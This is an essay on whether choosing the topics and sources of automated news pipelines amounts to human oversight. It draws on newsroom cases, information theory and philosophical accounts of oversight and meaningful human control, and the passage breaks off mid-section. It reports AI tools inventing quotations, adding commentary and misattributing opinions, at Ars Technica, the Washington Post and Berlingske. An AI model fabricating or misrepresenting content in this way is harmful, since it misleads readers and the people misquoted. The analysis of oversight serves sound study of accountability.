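# Does human control over inputs count as oversight of automated content pipelines?

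## The stages of an automated content pipeline and where people can intervene

An automated content pipeline is a chain of steps, mostly performed by software, that turns a chosen topic, source or goal into a finished text, report, audio item or program. Newsrooms, researchers and programmers use such pipelines, and in many of them nobody reads the result before it is used. The clearest examples are in news. For *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, Kahn (2026) interviewed five people behind outlets whose whole workflow depends on AI. A database built by the journalist Katya Gorchinskaya lists about 30 such outlets worldwide. Some have an editor who reads every story, while at others a person picks the subject or writes the rules and software does the rest.

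Whether choosing the subject counts as oversight depends partly on what a person at that stage can see and still change.

### Templates, language models and agents

Earlier newsroom automation mostly filled in templates. A person wrote sentences in advance, with gaps for names and numbers, and software filled the gaps from a table of data. *How can AI agents support journalists' work?* (2025) gives the Associated Press's automated reports on company earnings as an example. Anyone who has read the template has in effect read the wording of every item it will produce, though the data or the rule for choosing between two sentences can still be wrong.

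A language model, by contrast, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it produces text by repeating that prediction. A person steers it with a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language. The wording is new each time, so nobody can have read it beforehand. The text may also contain a hallucination, which is a fluent statement, figure or quotation with no basis in the source. In February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica withdrew an article because an AI tool had invented quotations for a real person (*Editor's Note*, 2026).

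An AI agent is a language model running in a loop, with tools such as a search engine. *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025) describes a simple one. At each turn, the agent receives the headline, some first-hand material, the current draft and the results of its earlier searches. It then selects an action, such as searching again or inserting or removing a passage. The loop repeats until the agent issues a stop command, and a last step rephrases the draft as a publishable article. The headline and the first-hand material come from outside the loop, and the agent selects everything else that goes into the article.

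### One news summary, from choice to correction

In an invented case, a city publishes a 60-page audit of its bus service, and a small news site's pipeline turns it into a 150-word summary. According to the audit, 12% of buses ran late last winter, down from 18% the winter before. The summary reverses the change and reports a rise from 12% to 18%.

Somebody first has to choose the audit. That person sees a title, a publisher and perhaps the opening page, and can accept it, refuse it or pick something else. The mistake does not exist yet. People can choose individual documents or only the sources from which software selects them. Ryan Merket, the founder of the US outlet RuntimeWire, chose an individual document when he spotted a disclosure about OpenAI's agents in the transcript of a conference talk, judged it newsworthy and fed the transcript to his system. Usually he leaves that choice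 to software. Merket (2026) explained in *How I Built RuntimeWire* that a program checks every 30 seconds which feeds, web pages and social media lists are due for a visit, and that a small, fast language model then sorts up to 25 candidate stories at a time. The software therefore picks the stories, using feeds Merket chose and a sorting prompt he wrote.

Next the pipeline gathers its material. A person who steps in at this stage can see the documents the summary will be based on, add missing ones and remove bad ones. Some pipelines stop here by design. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) describes one that runs once a day and has four parts: keyword filters on news feeds, a module that collects the text of each article, a language model that assesses it, and a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet shows a description, key details and a newsworthiness score from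 1 to 5 for each item. A reporter on the beat judged the results in a one-week field test. Language models tended to give higher scores than human annotators did, so a cut-off that seems strict may let through more items than an editor expects.

The pipeline also has standing instructions, which are rules, templates or prompts that a person writes once and that apply to every item. The owner of the bus pipeline might have written "give every figure with its year". Someone working at this stage can change all future summaries with one sentence, but without seeing any of them. Some rules are easier to enforce than others. The Italian outlet Redazione Zero has a public charter that bans crime and court reporting. Software can enforce such a ban fairly simply by discarding those stories, whereas an instruction to report figures correctly only makes correct figures more likely.

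Generation takes seconds or minutes. A person could watch the text appear or read the log of an agent's searches, and could stop or restart the run. At this stage, the two percentages are reversed.

In many pipelines the next stage is an automated check, in which a test, a proof checker or a second model accepts or rejects an output without a person reading it. A person usually sees a score or a verdict at this stage and can change the threshold. A check that every number in the summary also occurs in the audit would pass the faulty sentence, since 12 and 18 both occur there. A second model that compared the two texts sentence by sentence might catch the error. At the news outlet Redazione Zero, separate AI verifiers can block a story. The Croatian outlet Moj Kraj scores its drafts on neutrality and other factors, and only 20 to 30 of about 100 a day clear the threshold, according to Abu-Fadel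 (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*.

Output review means that a person examines the substance of a finished item before use and can change or reject it. This is the first stage at which anyone can see the sentence about the buses. The sentence reads well and nobody at the bus site has read the audit, so the reviewer will find the fault only by opening the audit. Review seems easier at Cleveland.com's rewrite desk, as described in CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). Reporters there send in their notes, an editorial specialist has a chatbot turn them into an article, and both the specialist and the reporter check the result. The reporter was there and knows what people said, which helps because the chatbot gets quotations wrong most often. Both check quotations closely, and Leila Atassi, the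 editor in charge, said that no such error had reached publication, though that is the newsroom's own account.

At the publication stage, a person may see an item's headline in a queue and can hold or release the item. This counts as review only if the person has also read the item.

People can also correct errors after publication. If a bus driver who knows the audit writes in, an editor can compare the complaint with the faulty sentence and amend or withdraw the summary, but cannot reach everyone who has already read it. Redazione Zero promises readers who challenge an article a response within 48 hours, and its publisher, Emilio Salmeri, makes the final decision himself. "The system writes, but it does not rule on its own conduct," he said. The outlet has published four corrections, one of them over a misinterpreted fact-check. That number is low, but it includes only the faults that somebody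 noticed.

### Input control and its neighbours

Input control means that a person chooses the topic, source or task but does not examine what the system produces. In the bus case, the person only hands over the audit. Standing instructions reach further because they apply to every item, but the person who writes them need not know that the bus audit exists. Output review is the only one of these practices in which somebody knows what a particular item contains in time to stop it. In sampling, a person reads some of the finished items, often after publication, to learn how often the pipeline makes mistakes. Someone who reads one summary in fifty may discover that the pipeline garbles percentages, but will probably never see the summary of the bus audit. Correction requires only that somebody notice an error, so nobody has to read the output routinely.

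Most real workflows mix these. Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, automatically publishes routine items from news feeds, while its founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every draft about a town hall meeting. He estimates that those drafts are about 90% ready, which still leaves him a good deal to correct. At RCTV, a site whose articles come from AI agents, the subject determines whether a person reviews a piece. Under its *AI policy*, the operator approves, changes or kills pieces in sensitive categories, including any that could involve the operator's other business interests. Routine coverage goes out "under the operator's standing editorial direction without per-piece review".

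Conventional news organisations differ on this too. ProPublica, the US investigative newsroom, requires its staff to review any work that involves AI. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* allows material such as chatbot answers to appear without prior review, provided that the tools have safeguards and editors monitor them regularly. This combines standing instructions with something like sampling. An outlet could truthfully describe either policy as "human oversight".

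Two newsrooms give different credit in their bylines for choosing inputs. A Cleveland.com reporter who only forwards a press release or meeting transcript to the rewrite desk has to share the byline with an "Express Desk", while Merket puts his name alone on every RuntimeWire story.

### Why reading is the first step to go

A person can choose an item in seconds or write a rule once in an hour, but reading takes time for every item, and a pipeline can produce an almost unlimited number of them. At ten minutes a draft, Moj Kraj's hundred daily drafts would take one person nearly 17 hours. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) found that the business site published at least 52 AI-assisted articles under a single byline on one day in October. Merket built RuntimeWire betting that one person with the right automation "can out-publish a newsroom", though not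 out-report one, which he could not do if he had to read everything closely. In *A replay of the “are bloggers journalists?” debate but with AI*, Ingram described many of RuntimeWire's articles as appearing automatically or with minimal oversight.

The other pressure to skip review is speed. RuntimeWire published its story on the OpenAI disclosure about six minutes after Merket supplied the transcript, so the research, the writing and any human reading had to fit into that time. But the story also appeared three hours before the magazine Wired's, and spending twenty minutes reviewing the draft and the transcript would have left most of that lead intact. Speed therefore seems a weak reason to skip review of a single important story, and the number of stories is a stronger one.

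Newsrooms can also choose to drop review. At Scroll, an Indian news site, checking AI-assisted work with a "fine-tooth comb" was wearing out the staff, so managers limited how much of it each person must review, according to Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*. At *Journal Métro* in Montreal, the only human employee, the editor-in-chief, verifies every draft. Redazione Zero has given up both human review and human selection. Two agents gather the news each morning, the system selects and writes the stories, and Salmeri neither picks nor approves any of them. Where people still act on individual items before publication, though, choosing them is usually the step that remains, because it takes so little effort.

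### Two answers

Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, observed that the threshold for what counts as oversight "is being defined in real-time". Two answers compete.

One view is that whoever sets the agenda is in charge. Merket told Kahn that his editorial responsibility starts before an article exists, with building the system, choosing its priorities, setting its standards, deciding what it may publish automatically and designing the safeguards that halt it. If a story is wrong, he said, "it is my problem to fix". This view has merit, since editors of large newsrooms have never read everything they publish; they hire, set standards and step in when something goes wrong. Early decisions can also prevent more harm than reading articles before publication does. Because Redazione Zero carries no crime reporting, it is very unlikely to accuse an innocent person of a crime,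 and it doesn't need a reviewer to catch that mistake.

On the second answer, output that nobody has looked at has not been overseen. The bus audit was a sensible choice and the instruction about figures was sound, but the summary was still false. Ars Technica already had a written rule against publishing AI-generated material except as a labelled demonstration, but the invented quotations still appeared. A defender of this view can also reply to the comparison with large newsrooms. An editor-in-chief who skips a story relies on the reporter who wrote it and usually on a second editor who read it, either of whom could have noticed an error, while a pipeline with input control alone has nobody in that position.

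The second answer also has a gap. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that people can't tell whether a system uses male pronouns too often from one translated text, but can from 10,000. An editor could read each item carefully, approve them all and miss the pattern.

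## What choosing the input decides and what it leaves open

Some people regard setting the agenda as oversight, while others want somebody to look at the output. They disagree partly about how much of a finished item is already settled once a person has chosen what the system will work on. Depending on the pipeline, that choice settles anything from little more than the subject to nearly everything. A little probability theory makes this difference exact.

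### The variation the chooser has not settled

The finished item y depends on the chosen input x, such as the bus audit, the standing instructions s, and the model m, which here means whatever software does the writing. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same audit and instructions can produce different summaries on different runs. The probability distribution P(y | x, s, m), where the bar means "given", assigns a probability to every text that could come out. Each run of the pipeline draws one text from this distribution. Whoever picks the audit has in effect picked a distribution, and won't know which text came out without reading the summary.

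Some distributions are narrow and others are wide. Entropy, a measure from information theory, expresses the width in bits. If only one text is possible, the entropy is zero. Two equally likely texts make one bit, four make two bits, and every further doubling adds one more. The conditional entropy H(Y | X, S) is the average of this quantity over the inputs and instructions that the pipeline receives, with the model held fixed:

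H(Y | X, S) = − Σ P(x, s) Σ P(y | x, s) log₂ P(y | x, s)

The first sum runs over the combinations of input and instructions, and the second over the texts that each combination could produce. H(Y | X, S) measures the variation in the output that remains once the input and instructions are set. It is zero for a fixed template, since each set of figures gives only one text, but large for a language model. If a model had just two equally likely ways to continue at each of 100 words, the entropy would be 100 bits, and there would be about 10³⁰ possible summaries.

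Choosing the input still decides a great deal about the output, even with a language model. Before anyone picks a document, the next item could be about buses, football or an election. The choice reduces the variation in the output from H(Y) to H(Y | X, S), and information theorists call this drop the mutual information between inputs and output. An editor who picks the bus audit has ruled out nearly every text about anything else, so Merket has a point when he says that his responsibility starts before an article exists. But the choice doesn't determine which of the many possible texts about the audit readers get, and some of those texts swap the two percentages.

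The output distribution also depends on the model. If the supplier replaces the model, the distribution shifts even though x and s stay the same, and a person who only picks documents may never notice.

Entropy needs careful interpretation because it measures variation, not accuracy. For example, if a programmer building a template for transport statistics swaps the columns for the two winters, every summary will reverse the change in late buses. All the summaries will be false even though the entropy is zero.

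Harmless rewording also counts as variation. If a language model reverses the bus figures in one run out of ten, the uncertainty over whether a given summary has them right is about 0.47 bits. Ten places where the model picks evenly between two synonyms, such as "late" and "delayed", add 10 bits, about twenty times as much, without misleading anyone. We can therefore infer little from a high total for the whole text about how often the facts are wrong, because the relevant variation is in what the text asserts.

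A programmer can also set many language models to pick the most probable next word every time, which brings the entropy close to zero. The output is then repeatable, but unlike a template's output, it can't be predicted without running the model and reading the result.

### Earnings reports and an earthquake

Until 2014, reporters at the Associated Press, the US news agency, wrote up the quarterly results of about 300 companies by hand. The agency then announced that Wordsmith, a program from Automated Insights that used figures from Zacks Investment Research, would let it publish up to 4,400 such stories a quarter. In 2015, the journalism magazine Nieman Reports described how Philana Patterson, an assistant business editor at the agency, prepared the program.

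Patterson and her colleagues settled on a handful of storylines based on whether a company had made a profit or a loss, beaten or missed analysts' forecasts, and done better or worse than a year earlier. They then had to give the program exact ranges for large and small gaps between results and forecasts, which a human writer can judge roughly. Those ranges determine which words appear and whether a missed forecast goes into the headline.

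Even this system's output has an entropy slightly above zero, because Wordsmith picks some words partly at random. It is more likely to pick "misses" than "falls short of", so the same figures can produce different sentences. But the AP chose the vocabulary in advance, and every variant reports the same fact.

In the first quarter, editors checked the data and wording of every draft. Later they let most of the stories go out unread. In *Automated earnings stories multiply*, Patterson told White that by then almost the only remaining cause of error was a number that somebody had entered wrongly at the start, and that there were far fewer errors than when staff wrote the reports. She told Nieman Reports that the AP had traced only two published errors to the algorithm since the launch. She declined to give exact error rates, so the only evidence for the comparison with human writers is the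 agency's own account, and the two errors are only the ones that somebody noticed. Still, two is very few when the AP publishes some 3,500 of these stories a quarter.

A mistake in a template repeats itself, so editors can easily find it by reading a few drafts, and one repair fixes every later item. ProPublica learned this when it used software to write short profiles of 52,000 US schools. Most of the early drafts contained errors, usually figures in the wrong part of the text. Editors marked up the drafts and developers changed the code, and after several rounds the editors trusted the system. Reading the rules and a few drafts had largely replaced reading all 52,000 profiles.

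Most of the remaining errors at the AP were already present in the source material. In July 2015, Netflix published its results just as it split each of its shares into seven, and the figures that reached Wordsmith did not account for the split. The program falsely reported that the share price had fallen 71% and that the company had missed forecasts for earnings per share. The price had actually more than doubled since the start of the year. Doubling a price and then dividing it by seven leaves two sevenths of the original, a 71% drop, so Wordsmith had calculated correctly from the wrong input. It had no check to flag implausible results. The AP corrected the story, but uncorrected copies stayed online at outlets that had taken it from the wire.

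The Los Angeles Times had a similar accident in June 2017. Its program Quakebot takes the size and place of an earthquake from a US Geological Survey (USGS) alert and inserts them into a template. That month it reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. According to iMediaEthics, researchers at the California Institute of Technology were updating the old record when the USGS email system changed the year to 2025 and sent out an alert. CBS News noted that the alert dated the earthquake in the future. A rule that compared the earthquake's date with the current date would have stopped the report.

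A spokesperson for the newspaper said that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication, but the newspaper also described the tweet it deleted as automated. Either the editor missed the error or some of the output was published without review. The newspaper later pointed out that people in Los Angeles would have felt a real earthquake of that size before the email arrived. A reviewer in the city could have considered this too.

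For both programs, controlling the input meant controlling the result. With correct data, the Netflix story and the earthquake report would have been correct or would not have been written. The USGS responded to the false alarm by requiring a person to confirm such alerts, which protected Quakebot's readers without any change to Quakebot.

Templates also determine what a story leaves out. In August 2017, the sportswear company Under Armour announced a restructuring with layoffs, at a cost of $110 million to $130 million, and its shares fell 10% that day. The AP's automated story reported a quarterly loss of $12.3 million and results above expectations, but did not mention the restructuring. Roush (2017), in *What can't be captured by a computer writing earnings stories*, quotes this example from the business journalist Max Frumes. The story contained nothing false, but whoever chose earnings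 figures as the input had also ruled out any mention of a restructuring, probably without thinking of it.

### Sound sources, faulty scripts

In December 2025 the Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", an app feature in which two synthetic hosts talk through the news. The feature drew only on the Post's own journalism, which is about as good a source as a news organisation can have. Chappell (2025), in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, reports that one language model turns an article into a short script, a second checks the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads the result.

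The Washington Post, software and the listener each choose part of the input for the Post's AI-personalized podcasts. The Post limits the pool to its own articles, and software picks about four stories based on the listener's reading and listening history. The listener can change the topics, the hosts and the length, from four to eight minutes, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. A listener who taps "politics" decides far less about the content than an editor who picks one article, and neither of them sees the script.

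Within two days of the podcasts' launch, Washington Post staff had found invented and misattributed quotations, commentary that the system had added, and hosts presenting a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. Tani (2025) reported this in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, citing four people at the Post. Darcy (2025), in *The Post's A.I. 'Disaster'*, found similar complaints in internal messages. These are transformation errors, meaning mistakes that the system adds to sound material.

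The Post had known of the problem beforehand. Tani (2025) revealed in *'Iterate through'* that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed in three rounds of internal tests. These percentages overstate how often the scripts were false. Testers could only mark a script as publishable or not, so a clumsy script could fail as well as one with a fabricated quotation. The company had also told them to fail a script when in doubt, because it wanted the longest possible list of problems. But even if half of the failures in the best round were precautionary, about a third of the scripts in that round would still have been unfit to publish.

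Script length may matter as well. If each tested script covered four stories, and faults occurred independently in each story, a 68% failure rate would mean that about one story in four had a fault. A script with more stories is less likely to be free of faults, even if the model handles each story just as well.

The Post's internal review also concluded that further small changes to the prompts, which serve as standing instructions, were unlikely to help much and might add new risks. A corrected rule in Wordsmith changes every later story in a known way, but a new sentence in a prompt only changes the probability of different outputs, so somebody has to test a new batch of scripts to learn its effect. The product team still recommended releasing the feature, with a label saying that it was unfinished and could make errors. The Post was still experimenting with personalised podcasts in May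 2026, according to Me, Myself, and AI's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026).

Experienced people choosing individual documents have had the same problem. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used three chatbots to summarise reports for his blog on journalism and wrote from the summaries. A journalist at NRC, a newspaper Vandermeersch had once edited, found quotations he could not verify in 15 of 53 posts. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) includes the case in a running list of such failures. The sources were real and well chosen, but the chatbots' summaries attributed words to people who had not said them. One source was a special issue of the Columbia Journalism Review, and one of the people misquoted from it describes the experience in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026).

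### When the chosen source never arrives

At the Danish daily Berlingske, the process failed between choosing a source and giving it to the AI tool. In May 2026 the newspaper published an article about a report in which Denmark's official economic advisers compared treating drinking water with banning pesticides to protect it. Aarli-Grøndalen (2026) reported in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater* that a journalist had used an internal AI tool against the newspaper's rules. The tool was supposed to summarise what experts had said in an earlier Berlingske article. According to Tobitt, that article was never included in the material given to the tool, and the tool made up its results.

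The published text quoted three experts. A journalist at a rival newspaper, Information, could not trace two of them. The third existed but worked at a different university from the one named in the article and had never spoken to Berlingske. The journalist's enquiry alerted Berlingske, which removed a seven-paragraph section and corrected two other quotations.

One of those corrections concerned a real passage in the advisers' report, which said that treatment would have to become very cheap before it was preferable to a ban, "despite uncertainty" about both estimates. The published quotation left out the uncertainty. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) prints both versions but does not say whether the tool or the journalist made the cut. Shortened quotations like this are harder to spot than invented professors because most of the words are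 real.

In the notation above, the journalist believed that x was a newspaper article, but the x that reached the model was a request with nothing attached. A language model has a probability distribution over texts for that input too, and in this case it produced fluent quotations from plausible academics. A template with an empty data field would more likely have stopped or printed a visible gap. A failure of input control therefore led to invented text reaching readers. A programmer can easily guard against this by making the software refuse to run when the source is missing. That check would have prevented the invented experts but not the shortened quotation.

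Berlingske suspended the journalist and had an outside consultant check the journalist's other articles since the start of the year. The consultant found small errors in four of them, none connected with AI, and the journalist returned to work in June. The editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said the newspaper does not let AI write its articles and requires a journalist to rework whatever its AI tools produce. He said neither rule had been followed.

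### One thousand items

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a careful chooser can achieve. Suppose a pipeline publishes 1,000 items. Of the sources, 2% contain an error that passes into the item, and the system adds an error of its own to 10% of items. Suppose also that the two are independent, so that a faulty source makes a transformation error neither more nor less likely. An item is sound only if it escapes both, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.90, or 0.882. The share of flawed items is

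1 − (0.98)(0.90) = 0.118

or 118 items out of 1,000. Of these, 18 have only a source error, 98 have only a transformation error and 2 have both.

If an editor never let in a faulty source, the 18 items with only a source error would be sound. The other 100 would still be flawed, because the system damages them after the editor has chosen the sources. Perfect selection would therefore remove about 15% of the flawed items. A reviewer might catch some of the remaining 100, but under input control alone nobody checks for them.

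The outcome depends on which of the two rates is larger, as a few variations show.

| Pipeline (invented figures) | Source errors | Transformation errors | Flawed items per 1,000 | Flawed items with perfect sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested template | 2% | 0.1% | 21 | 1 |
| Language model, sources chosen by an editor | 2% | 10% | 118 | 100 |
| Same, with half the transformation errors | 2% | 5% | 69 | 50 |
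| Language model, sources found by software | 8% | 10% | 172 | 100 |

With the template, perfect sources remove about 95% of the flawed items, so the AP could reasonably concentrate on its data. With the language model, halving the transformation errors prevents 49 flawed items, more than twice as many as perfect sources would. An editor with limited time would probably do better to improve the language model pipeline's prompt, model or checks than its list of feeds.

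Treating the two kinds of error as independent is a simplification. Long documents full of tables may well contain more mistakes and also be harder to summarise, in which case both kinds of error would affect the same items more often. That would change the total only slightly, because with 20 items affected by source errors and 100 by transformation errors, the number of flawed items must lie between 100 and 120.

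The calculation understates the chooser's influence because it assumes that the system damages 10% of every kind of material. A person who chooses the work can lower that rate by choosing work that the system does well.

### Where choosing well does most

Suppose half of the 1,000 items are easy, such as short press releases with one figure, and the system adds errors to 4% of them. The other half are hard, such as 60-page audits, and the system adds errors to 16%. The average is still 10%, and the pipeline still produces 118 flawed items. If the editor drops the hard half, about 30 of the remaining 500 items are flawed. The rate falls from 11.8% to 5.9%, a much larger improvement than perfect sources would bring, but the site no longer covers audits and the editor still has not read any of the output.

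The AP accepted duller stories for the sake of accuracy. Other customers of Automated Insights had Wordsmith explain which factors lay behind a trend, but the AP left such analysis out. It also sorted companies by how much human attention their stories received. Reporters always added their own work on 80 companies, and editors reviewed the stories on another 220. Lisa Gibbs, the agency's business editor, has said that automated stories tend to go wrong when a company's situation is complicated, for instance after a merger or when it reports profits by its own method alongside the standard one, according to an article excerpted by Talking Biz News. An editor who knows this can send every company with a recent merger to a reporter. But sorting can miss a complication that is absent from the data. In the Netflix case, the data did not reflect the share split, so a sorting rule that relied on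 the same data would have classed the story as routine.

It also helps to supply the source rather than only a topic. Handing over the audit settles which facts are available, whereas typing "problems with the buses" leaves the software to find its own material, and an agent with a vague goal has even more left to decide. If the software's own finds are wrong four times as often, the number of flawed items rises from 118 to 172, as the last row of the table shows. An editor, a second model or a sceptical reader can also compare the output with a supplied document. The Washington Post's staff could recognise invented quotations quickly because the real articles were in the newspaper's own archive.

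Excluding risky subjects can prevent serious errors, even though it may barely reduce the total number. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items are crime reports, and the system adds errors to 10% of them, as it does to the other items. Excluding the crime reports prevents 5 of the 100 transformation errors. But one of those 5 might have named the wrong person as a suspect, which is the harm that Redazione Zero's ban on crime reporting avoids. Many of the other 95 are misspelt names and garbled dates.

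Such a ban works only if the subject is clear from the information available to the chooser, or the sorting software, at the time. The bus audit would pass, because its title and opening page are about punctuality. If page 43 mentions that the police are investigating a depot manager, the summary may mention it too, and may get the name wrong.

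## What a person must be able to do for it to count as oversight

An editor who bans crime reports and supplies reliable documents may spare readers much harm. People disagree about whether to call this oversight, partly because they use words like "control" differently. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compared online communities that discuss AI agents and found that "human control" came up across them without a shared meaning. People in communities concerned with deploying agents meant limits on what an agent may do, while those in more social communities meant legitimacy, identity and who answers for an agent's behaviour.

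### Control, oversight and accountability

Control means shaping what happens. Oversight means learning how something is going and being able to correct it. Accountability means having to answer for it.

A person can have control, oversight or accountability without having the other two. Whoever picks the bus audit controls the subject of the summary. A colleague who compares the draft with the audit and can stop its publication oversees the summary, even if she had no say in the subject. The site's publisher may have to explain the error to the bus company, despite having been on holiday at the time.

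Researchers define oversight differently, but most definitions tend to include both monitoring and intervening. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, require at least one person to monitor a system's operation and output and to intervene when the risks call for it. They add that oversight doesn't arise by accident, so an organisation must assign someone to it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, require an overseer to be prepared for the task and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially.

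Baum and Laux also explain how a company can truthfully claim to have a "human in the loop" and still have no overseer. They compare a person in the loop to a gate, because the process produces nothing until that person acts. An overseer is more like a switch, because the system runs without the overseer, who can redirect or stop it. Someone who has to hand over each document is a gate, and so is someone who clicks "approve" on every item without looking. Merket was a gate when he fed RuntimeWire the conference transcript, but he is not one for the stories his software picks. The same person can be both a gate and a switch, but choosing the inputs is not enough to make someone an overseer.

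### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. Oversight is effective only if a person can do this reliably, which requires four conditions. Some available action must be able to avert the harm, and the person must know about that action, be able to carry it out and want to do so.

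| Condition | What it requires | Does input control meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that makes a real difference, such as pressing a stop button that works | Yes before the run, because the person can withhold the document. Afterwards, only if the person can also hold or withdraw the item |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what would help | Not for the finished item |
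| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and follow through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can undermine | Usually, since choosing takes little stamina |
| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce the risks, with due regard for other interests | Possibly, but a person can choose inputs without caring about errors |

Input control fails mainly on the condition of epistemic access, though that condition does not require perfect knowledge. Someone who knows that the pipeline reverses one comparison in ten can switch it off or add a check. But they have no reason to suspect the bus summary more than any other, so a button for withdrawing individual stories is of little use to them.

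An overseer's intentions can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager whose duty to invite the best candidates may clash with the duty to guard against an unfair hiring system. A publisher whose income depends on the number of stories has a similar conflict, because stopping the pipeline to investigate a suspicion costs money.

The conditions may also affect one another. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than people who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a crash. This doesn't establish that they knew less, but it suggests that giving someone the title of overseer without real options may also weaken their sense of being involved.

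According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. They summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Taken literally, this would excuse an editor who could read the bus summary in one minute but makes a point of never reading anything, because that editor does not know about the error. One remedy is to treat an editor who could easily find the error as having access to that knowledge. Another is to base responsibility on the earlier decision not to read.

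### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) treat earlier decisions as relevant to control. They developed their account for weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. They argue that being in the loop is not enough for control, since a person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

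Tracking concerns the system, whose behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what a person would believe if the facts were different. For the bus summary, tracking requires two things:

- If the audit reported that fewer buses ran late, the summary would report a fall.
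- If the audit reported that more buses ran late, the summary would report a rise.

One correct summary can't establish both. Suppose a model writes that late buses "rose" in nearly every audit summary, because most such audits in its training text reported bad news. It will be right whenever the service has got worse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and so would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. They accept that no system responds correctly every time, so people have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

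Input control can help with tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists could remain under meaningful control if it had its own lane. Keeping crime reports out of a pipeline works similarly. But the two writers also require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, and a person who looks only at the audits going into a pipeline can't verify that it summarises them correctly.

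Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably react to him or her because of those effects. These two kinds of understanding can easily be split between people. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, which leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap. A news site that rents its model could have the same gap if the supplier knows how often the model invents quotations but the editor who signs the corrections doesn't.

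Merket probably passes this test, since he built RuntimeWire's pipeline and says he is responsible for fixing its errors. Someone who types topics into a tool they bought may accept blame for its mistakes without understanding how it makes them.

Tracing also applies to an editor who deliberately never reads the items. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, we can trace an unseen error back to the editor's decision to publish without reading. This makes the editor responsible for the error, but not an overseer of the item.

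Two later works apply tracing outside engineering. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts it to research, where it fails if a scientist cannot understand, by the standards of the discipline, how the behaviour in question unfolds. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies a much stricter version to AI-assisted papers, which tests whether the person directing the work understood what the AI produced and endorses it as their own. Under that version, Merket would have to read every story. Whether an input controller passes therefore depends on whether tracing requires them to understand the system or the text.

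Neither condition requires anyone to be present when the system acts. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures when they plan an operation keep control even if no operator takes part in the attack. Others insist on a human decision close to the time of each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come well before its effects, but not that existing procedures will guarantee it, because commanders may not understand the weapons well enough. They also say that people who use such systems have a duty to check them first. For example, a pilot should find out before take-off, or have somebody else find out, whether the aircraft's systems will allow the right response in an emergency. Their account is probably the most favourable to input control of those described here, but it still requires an inspection that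 choosing a document doesn't include.

### The argument against input control

The case against treating input control as oversight has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Oversight requires a way to learn that something is going wrong.
2. Choosing inputs supplies no such way.
3. Therefore, input control alone is not oversight.

The first premise is the monitoring part of the definitions above, and it implies that reducing risk is not enough for oversight. A fire door reduces the harm a fire can do, but we would say that a guard who can hear the smoke alarm oversees the building at night, not the person who fitted the door.

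Probability helps to explain the second premise. Before the run, someone who knows the pipeline well can estimate P(E | x, s, m), the probability that the system adds an error (E) to the item, given the input (x), the instructions (s) and the model (m). In the invented figures above, it was 16% for hard documents such as audits. If the person never sees the output or hears anything about it, the estimate is still 16% after the run, whether the summary is right or reversed. A colleague who compares the summary with the audit can move the estimate close to 0% or 100%.

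A person who reads an audit before choosing it as an input may notice that two of its tables disagree, and so discover an error in the source. Choosing inputs carefully can therefore be a kind of oversight of the sources, but it doesn't show what the system later does with them.

### Selection and steering as forms of control

Organisation theorists have long treated selection as real control, which is a reason to doubt the first premise. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, studied the parts division of a large company. Its purchasing department had only 22 employees and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouses that stored and shipped those items needed about 1,400 employees, including about 150 managers. Ouchi attributed the difference to how each was controlled. Purchasing agents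 relied on a market, where they could judge a fair price by comparing competing bids, while warehouse foremen had to watch the workers and apply rules.

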